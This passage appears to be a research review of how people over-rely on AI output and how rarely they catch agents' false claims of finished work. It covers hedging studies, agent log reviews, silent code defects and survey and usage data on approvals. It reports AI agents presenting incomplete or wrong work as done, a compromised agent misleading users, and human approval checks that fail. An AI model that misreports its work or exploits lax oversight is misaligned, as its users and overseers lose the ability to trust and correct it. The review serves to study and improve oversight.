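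The conversations were substantially more persuasive than the single line. But the conversations, unlike the line, contained arguments, so wording alone may not explain the difference. The model could also flatter people, the tactic most closely associated with success. An agent's closing message isn't normally meant to win an argument. A record of good advice did not increase reliance on the conversations significantly more than reliance on the single line.

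Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared AI replies that gave only an answer with replies that added a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, or both. They gave 308 people eight obscure factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance, answered half of them correctly.

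| Reply | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Would ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points for right answers and by about 5 for wrong ones. Since Theta was right half the time, people answered correctly slightly more often with an explanation (47.7 per cent) than without one (44.5 per cent). The explanations made people rely more on Theta without leaving them worse off overall, though people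 did worse on the questions that Theta got wrong.

### Ease of reading, length and confidence

Prose may strengthen reliance because readers use shortcuts to judge it. They may assume that a text is true if it is easy to read, that it took effort if it is long, and that its writer is competent if it sounds confident.

Ease of reading is the hardest of these to assess from experiments with AI, because language models wrote most of the messages and nearly all the messages were easy to read. None of the experiments described here varied ease of reading alone. Kim and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people found even explanations with little content compelling, and in which superficial features influenced people more when they lacked time or knowledge. People who read an agent's summary instead of its trace are often short of time and may also lack knowledge.

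The evidence on length is more direct. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied both the length of the message and the confidence it expressed. The shortest messages were sentences like "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with a median length of nine words. The longest had medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model that wrote them.

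People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the measure Advani used for the automated judges, where guessing scores 0.5, people scored about 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine-word messages, a difference that could be due to chance.

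The nine-word messages are the most like an indicator light in that research, although they are still first-person sentences. The ratings measured trust rather than reliance. Longer messages also contained reasons, so readers may have responded to those rather than to the length. Either way, the extra text made readers more confident without giving them better grounds for confidence.

In the same experiment, expressions of confidence strongly affected ratings. People rated answers introduced with "I am sure" above those introduced with "I am somewhat sure", and rated "I am not sure" lowest of the three. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88 per cent for "I'm sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each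 is based on only about 25 judgements. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between 4 and 88 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

An earlier experiment by some of the Theta study's researchers isolates the effect of wording better than any of these. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight medical questions. Most participants had help from an AI that was wrong on half of the questions. For one group, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in some replies with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" and left the rest unchanged. Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

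People who saw the AI's replies without hedges gave the same answer as the AI 80.9 per cent of the time. First-person hedges on some of the replies reduced this to 74.8 per cent. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. People who never saw the AI's replies gave the same answer as the AI 58.4 per cent of the time. Seeing unhedged replies therefore raised agreement by about 22 points, and first-person hedges reduced that gain by about six points.

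The hedges helped on balance, reducing overreliance but falling far short of eliminating it. Overall accuracy was 63.9 per cent without hedges and 72.8 per cent with first-person ones. People who had no AI did slightly better, at 74.2 per cent, because they weren't exposed to its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, only 33.0 per cent of those who saw unhedged replies answered correctly, compared with 64.7 per cent of those without the AI.

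### What "cognitive surrender" measures

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call the habit of adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They tested it in three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

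In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult an AI chat assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time.

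| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8 per cent figure probably overstates how much the assistant misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones that come easily to mind, and people without the AI got more than half of their answers wrong, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake by themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the harm when they did open it was probably greater.

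Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence to 77.0 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for people without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice became less willing to admit they didn't know something, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

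Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative and therefore examine it less. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because they varied whether the assistant was right and not how it expressed itself. The experiments show that people often adopt an AI's wrong answers, but people might have done so just as often if the assistant had displayed only a number.

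### How prose could make people more careful

When an AI agent summarizes its work, it can express doubt, admit that part of the work is missing, contradict itself, point to evidence and answer questions. Any of these could alert the user to a failure, so a fluent summary might lead to less misplaced reliance than an indicator light that is only on or off.

In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, 34 per cent of people reported searching the internet for themselves when a reply had a first-person hedge, compared with 23 per cent when it had none. So the hedges made people doubt the answer and also prompted some of them to check it. But this helps only if an agent expresses doubt in the right places. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, only about one in five reports on incomplete work mentioned the gap.

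Occasional hedging could also lead readers to take the absence of a hedge as a guarantee. One participant in the medical experiment wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time". But the group results show little sign of this. The two groups that saw some hedges agreed with the unhedged replies 79.5 and 84.7 per cent of the time, close to the 80.9 per cent in the group that saw none.

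Contradictions can also expose a mistake. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent explanations. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

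Sources did more than explanations to help people reject wrong answers, as the table for the Theta experiment shows. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open any. Part of this gap may be because more careful people are more likely to click. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages. Broken or irrelevant links would probably have helped less, and might even have made a wrong answer look better supported.

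The same table casts doubt on the value of being able to question an AI. Nearly two thirds of people would have asked a follow-up question after a wrong answer with no explanation, but only about a quarter would have if the wrong answer came with one. The explanation seems to have satisfied people. A detailed summary may likewise make users less likely to ask about what it leaves out.

Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on the AI's advice from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In a separate comparison, people relied on AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human ones 65 per cent. These findings suggest a problem with the argument, sometimes made, that people are sceptical of AI to begin with and good prose only brings their trust up to a sensible level.

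Some people are sceptical of AI. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, the 170 of 485 people who consulted the assistant at most once reported less trust in AI than the others. But people who read an agent's completion summary have usually chosen to give it a task, so sceptics are probably less common among them than in a general sample.

### The dispute over AI explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether they were right or wrong. In principle, explanations should instead help people tell good advice from bad by letting them see whether the AI's reasoning is sound.

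One response was that people weren't thinking about the explanations. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced overreliance with "cognitive forcing functions", program features that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. For example, a form might ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) put more weight on effort. They found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check. In the earlier model of checking, such an explanation lowers c, the effort a check takes. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, a reader has little reason to use it to check the answer and may just be reassured by its presence.

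These findings conflict less than they seem to, and the Theta experiment shows signs of both effects. When a consistent explanation accompanied an obscure fact, readers had more to believe but little they could check without looking something up, and they agreed with wrong answers more often. Readers could find the mistake in the explanation about Brazil by comparing two numbers. Agreement was lower for explanations of this kind, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict, but it remained high, so making a check easy doesn't ensure that people do it.

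People also need a reason to check. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the assistant, they rejected its wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were more selective about which answers to accept and not just more suspicious of the assistant.

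The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but results from Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback is very important. When people learned after each conversation whether they had answered correctly, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so people had not learned to prefer the better adviser. Users of agents may be like the people who got no feedback if a false completion claim has no consequence that they notice.

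More recent work has applied forced reflection to material closer to an agent's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested an assumptions prompt and a what-if prompt on people assessing AI-generated plans for office work. Participants rated how ready a plan was before and after the prompt, and the researchers recorded how many changed their rating. They measured overreliance separately, which matters because a changed rating isn't necessarily a better one.

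### From answers to reports of finished work

Kim and colleagues warn that their findings about Theta may not carry over to the automation of tasks. One important difference is that people can often check an answer by thinking about it, as with the price of the ball, whereas an airline customer needs outside evidence to know whether an agent issued a refund. Making users stop and think before they accept a summary will therefore help mainly if it leads them to look at such evidence.

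The same difference limits what an explanation can do, because an agent's reasons for saying that its work succeeded are further claims to check. A link to the test program's output, like the links that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest, would make checking easier in the way that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe. Such a link is more like Theta's sources than Theta's explanations, and many users may not open it.

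Error rates also differ between the experiments and the customer-service benchmark. In the experiments with medical questions, Theta and the puzzles, the AI was wrong about half the time, so people who accepted every answer did badly. By the earlier estimate, only about 7 per cent of success claims in the benchmark were false, so someone who accepted them all would usually be right. The experimental rates of overreliance measure how often people accept a wrong answer, and can't be used to estimate how often completion summaries mislead readers.

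People who read an agent's summary also tend to have less knowledge of their own to check it against. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people answered every question before they received advice. True advice was more persuasive than false advice only when they were already very confident in their own answer. A user who was away while the agent worked has no such answer, so a false report would presumably be harder to resist. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested people who had delegated a task.

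The effects of tone and length are more likely to carry over to completion summaries. People responded to expressions of confidence in medical, trivia and exam questions, and there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't do the same with descriptions of completed work. Hedging could even be more useful in a summary, because an agent that received an error message has a definite reason for doubt. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal estimate of its accuracy. This finding came from a later analysis that kept only the ratings of answers with matching wording. In the multiple-choice tests, the participants' own answers did not become more accurate.

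None of this shows that people rely more on a summary than on an indicator light. Plain signals can also mislead people, as when Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions. Nobody has shown that the students would have followed more of those instructions if they had come in a well-written paragraph.

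## Whether people catch a false success when they review an agent's work

People who review an agent's work can often check more than its closing message, such as the log, screenshots or the product itself. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers gave people this kind of evidence and recorded whether they noticed that the work was wrong. The faults were mostly wrong answers and defective code that the agent presented as finished. Nobody seems to have tested how many readers notice a single false sentence planted in a completion summary, so these experiments are the nearest substitute.

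### Small errors in long logs

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent operates a web browser and the user can watch, approve steps or take over. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, to encourage them to divide their attention as people do in ordinary use. The table leaves out attempts that timed out or hit technical problems.

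| Task | Attempts | Wrong results | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online shopping cart | 9 | 1 | An item was missing from the cart |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent could not find the youth price and estimated it |

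The error with the pizza order was a clear example of a false completion claim. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the log recorded three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items. The browser was on the same screen as the log, so a check would have taken seconds.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. The agent estimated the youth price in six attempts. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

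Some people noticed a problem but didn't correct it. One participant remarked that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, then added, "I'm just gonna trust it". Another noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. The 16 wrong results in 31 attempts therefore don't measure how often people missed an error.

### How a sensible process can hide a wrong result

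Nine of the 12 participants in the first study found the log too wordy or repetitive. For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand and asked people to use them to judge finished answers. Eight of these people had also taken part in the first study. Participants could still read the full log, and could click on parts of a display to see the relevant screenshots.

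| Display | Contents | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short text justifying the answer, with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

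Each display had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. One unusually obvious error could account for much of the specification's lead, so the ranking justifies little more than further testing.

Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". They seem to have concluded that the answer was right because they would have gone about the task in the same way. But a good plan can fail at a single step, for example if the agent opens the right page and misreads it, and a flowchart of the main actions doesn't show that error. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar inference about the relief valve.

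A sensible process is some evidence of a right answer, but it is much weaker than an odd process is as evidence of a wrong one. In an invented example, half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks sensible behind 95 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. A sensible process then lowers the chance that the answer is wrong only from 50 to about 46 per cent, while an odd one raises it to 80 per cent. Participants did find errors by noticing odd processes. In one task, the answer depended on a reviewer having a child, and a participant noticed that the agent had never checked this.

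The mere presence of evidence could reassure people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Leaving out the process didn't solve the problem either, because people then lost track of how the parts related to each other. They went back to the full log eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display.

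### Faster reviews and more confidence in wrong answers

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. The new interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to highlighted text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

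The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread of individual results. This makes it possible to compare effects on time, accuracy and confidence, which have different units. For two separate sets of results, the formula is:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the old one) / pooled standard deviation

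The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary, and pooling combines the figures for the two interfaces. J corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate an effect. With N results in total, it is approximately:

J = 1 − 3 / (4N − 9)

For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 270.8 seconds with the old interface and 229.6 with the new one. The pooled standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, and there were 26 such judgements, so the small-sample correction, J, is 0.97. The effect size is therefore 0.97 × (−41.2 / 61.7), or −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

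| Outcome | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For time it includes zero, so the 41-second saving could be due to chance. For accuracy it runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't show that the new interface is useless. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats judgements from the same person as independent.

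Going by the published averages, people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface and accepted the other 11. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected with the old interface. By a rough calculation, a study of this size would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gain in wrong answers caught only if the new interface raised the share from 54 to almost 90 per cent. Samples of 12 can reveal ways people go wrong, but they can't give a reliable error rate or rule out a moderate improvement.

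The checklist may have created some of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick that looked like a separate check. People also tended to verify the easiest parts. Nine of the 12 people checked things like the arithmetic, which could be correct even if the agent had started from the wrong price.

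Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Defects that passed the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, came closer to planting a false success. They had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it was wrong but passed the checks provided (a silent defect). In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

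Participants had to get a pass before handing in their work. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Much like the relief-valve lamp, a pass was accurate about what it measured, but the fault lay elsewhere. One participant still said that when both the tests and the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also treated test results as guarantees that code was correct.

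Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows that most of them had not simply accepted the pass.

| How far the participant got | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Looked into a risk specific to the task | 40 |
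| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test of this kind. The most common failure was running a check that wasn't relevant. In 23 cases, people only reran the supplied example or asked the agent in general terms to check its work.

In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. The supplied example or a test with a cancelled charge might not reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero, but participants had to consider that refunds might go wrong before they would choose that test.

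People who went beyond the required checks recognized the defect only about half of the time, so d in the earlier model of checking was about 0.5. About half of the solutions that passed at first were defective, so participants who made such a check and found nothing should still have put the chance of a defect at about one in three. Their confidence ratings suggest that most put it much lower.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found a defect, but their ratings of their own thoroughness were a better one. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. They probably had been more thorough, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some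 of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the share fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on the refund task.

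### Links, feedback and warnings

The most obvious remedy is to link claims to their evidence, and *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested an unusually thorough version. The system picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and opens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. If the user asked for apartments in Detroit and the agent searched in Highland Park, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

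Fourteen people each reviewed eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the HANSEL interface for four and an ordinary chat interface with source links for the other four. Both included the agent's log. Participants who ended up with the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL, compared with 168 with the chat interface, and reported less effort with HANSEL.

The gain in accuracy was much smaller. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer 67.9 per cent of the time with HANSEL and 60.7 per cent without it, a difference of two answers out of 28. Overall accuracy rose from 75.0 to 82.1 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some of the increase in confidence may have been justified, but Zhang and colleagues noticed that some people mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions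 without examining whether those actions were correct, the same reasoning that misled people with the flowchart.

The table compares these results with the other remedies researchers have tested on agents' work. "Caught" means the person rejected a wrong answer, replaced it with the right one, or fixed a defect, depending on the study.

| Remedy | Caught without it | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|
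| Checklist linked to the log (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Live evidence pages (Zhang and colleagues) | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Feedback on earlier work (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 10 of 36 | 18 of 35 |

Feedback looks like the most effective of these. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants after three tasks which of their solutions had been right, then gave them three more tasks. About 92 per cent made extra checks in silent-defect tasks before the feedback and 91 per cent afterwards, but the later checks were more likely to lead them to the defect. This fits the spacecraft simulations, in which people who had experienced a failure were more careful than people who had only been warned.

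But the study had no comparison group that continued without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants had also learned that the experiment contained hidden faults. One said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

Obvious failures seem to teach people less. Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed and a comment explained why, so a warning works well if the test behind it covers the fault. The effect of a visible failure on later work is less clear. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. One success may be enough to make people relax, but the 11 cases came from only six people. Participants also fixed about 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before any visible failure in the round, so the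 failure may not have helped much even at first.

None of these experiments tested the remedy that would have been most useful for the pizza order, a separate program that displays the cart's contents beside the agent's claim. The automatic checks on the Python code come closest. They show that such a program can help with the faults it covers but can also give false reassurance about the rest, even when people know its coverage is limited.

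People may be much less likely to notice a false success when someone has tampered with the agent. In an experiment with 303 participants, only 8.6 per cent noticed that a compromised agent was misleading them. This figure can't be used to estimate how many people would notice an honest mistake in a summary, because nobody designed that mistake to deceive them.

Another approach is to involve people before the agent finishes its work. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of supervising an agent that operates a computer. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 48 people tried two formats for confirming an agent's steps in multi-step tasks. Confirming steps could stop an early mistake from ruining the later ones. But it requires the user to stay available, and eight of the 12 people in the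 first Magentic-UI study said they wanted to leave the agent running and do something else.

Software could reduce that burden by choosing which decisions are worth a user's attention. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) organized the evidence from agents' work so that a monitoring model could identify important decisions and point to the evidence for each. This improved the scores of most of the eight models they tested. The scores measure whether the model finds the right decision and evidence. The HANSEL results suggest that a person given both may review the work faster without catching many more errors.

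## How often users check in everyday work

The researchers in those experiments asked people to review an agent's work. In ordinary work, users decide for themselves whether to look further than the closing message. None of the studies described here gives the share of claimed successes that users verify. They offer partial substitutes for that figure, each with its own bias.

| Evidence | What it captures | How it can mislead |
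|---|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews | Habits that people remember and are willing to report | People may overstate how careful they are |
| Usage logs | Approvals, interruptions and messages | A click looks the same whether or not the user read anything, and checks made in other programs leave no record |
| Complaints in recorded sessions | Errors that a user noticed and objected to | Errors that nobody noticed, or that users quietly fixed, are missing |

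### What developers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half used them every day, and the median respondent had used them for a year.

| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Compare the agent's output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect diffs, which show the lines that changed | 56% |
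| Carefully review most or all of the generated code | 52% |
| Rely on automated tests | 38% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |
| Often approve at least one kind of action without close review | 64% |
| Often meet claims of completion with parts missing or broken | 41% |

A developer who reads the changed code can check some of a summary's claims, such as that the agent corrected a function. But the code doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests or sent its changes to the right place. Logs could show this, but only a fifth of respondents kept or audited them, though others may have rerun the tests or looked at the shared copy.

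The 41 per cent figure partly depends on how often developers check. Developers can report frequent false claims of completion only if they discovered that the claims were false, by checking or by running into the consequences. A developer who never checks might honestly report that false claims are rare.

The 64 per cent figure sounds worse than the results for each kind of action. Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds, and the share of users who often approved a given kind without close review ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can also be sensible, as the model of checking implies.

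Developers who reviewed code closely were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Developers who inspected diffs did look more closely at four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands.

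Developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review. Of the 147 who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 103 (70%) often approved some kind of action this way, compared with 20 (43%) of the 46 who had heard of none. The odds were about three times as high in the first group.

One explanation is that heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more actions. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the odds were still 2.76 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). The survey was taken at one moment, so it can't show which came first or whether hearing about incidents makes people careless. But it doesn't support the hope that publicity about failures will make users check more. In the spacecraft simulations, too, warnings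 had much less effect than experiencing a failure.

The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. This is harder to reconcile with the model, in which a higher loss, L, should lead to more checking. These developers may have had other safeguards, such as a second reviewer, or they may have been thinking of routine commands.

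Effort (c in the model) seems to matter more. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Wu and colleagues did not use a random sample. They recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and 64 per cent of respondents lived in the United States. They discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished the survey implausibly fast. They may have discarded some genuine answers and kept some fraudulent ones. Respondents also described their own habits over about a month. If they overstated their diligence, the true share who review code carefully is below the reported 52 per cent, and the true share who approve quickly is above the reported 64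 per cent.

### What interviews and observation add

Dhanorkar and colleagues asked 17 developers to describe in their own words how they supervise agents. Most looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked only when something prompted them to, such as an unusually long run. They preferred to divide a job into small pieces and review each result. There is less to miss in a small piece, so a developer who ignores the agent's reasoning may still be supervising reasonably well.

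How much the developers reviewed afterwards depended on the job. One sometimes reviewed an agent's changes to an established product more strictly than a colleague's. Another, who builds prototypes for demonstrations, was happy with "letting the agent just run wild". This matches the model's prediction but differs from what Wu and colleagues found in safety-critical work. However, the developers in the interviews were talking about finished code, while the survey result concerns permission for actions.

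Repeated work also increased the effort of checking. When a developer found a fault and asked the agent to fix it, the agent might change other parts of the code as well, so the developer felt obliged to review everything again. A user who checks the first report thoroughly may well only skim later ones.

Several developers also judged the finished work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Comparing a summary with the plan does not check the work itself, and it could be particularly misleading because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured a drift towards abandoned plans.

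Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose experienced, heavy users, so the interviewees' habits may be better than average. Catalan and colleagues watched their four engineers work, which avoids relying on what people remember, and saw attention decline as a task went on.

### What usage logs record

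Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs, which cover far more people than surveys, to report how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the program asked for permission before each action, but users could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in over 40 per cent.

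Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic infers that, with experience, people switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That reading is reasonable, but users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also take on harder work, which needs more intervention however closely they watch. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting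 from the start, in which case part of the rise in automatic approval comes from differences between people.

People also supervised agents less on difficult work. Among programs that customers had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. If agents fail more often on complex tasks, people may be less involved in the work where agents' claims of success are less reliable.

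Later figures suggest that users often approve requests without reading them closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, since most requests are for safe, routine commands and even a careful user might approve nearly all of them.

In a more revealing experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one approval request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and they may have assumed that the test environment was safe. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing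 manual approval with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly. Even so, the fall within sessions is what one would expect if people get used to approving requests.

The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. So people do respond to some of what an agent shows them, perhaps because plans are rarer and easier to read than commands. Completion summaries are too, which is a reason not to assume that users accept 97 per cent of them. But users usually need evidence from outside a summary to reject it as false, whereas they can reject a plan because it isn't what they want.

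The approval figures also omit the least supervised work. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, so they produced no approvals. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated reviewer by default, so future counts of human approvals will cover a smaller and smaller share of the work. Some of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, which ran in August and September, may already have switched to the automated reviewer.

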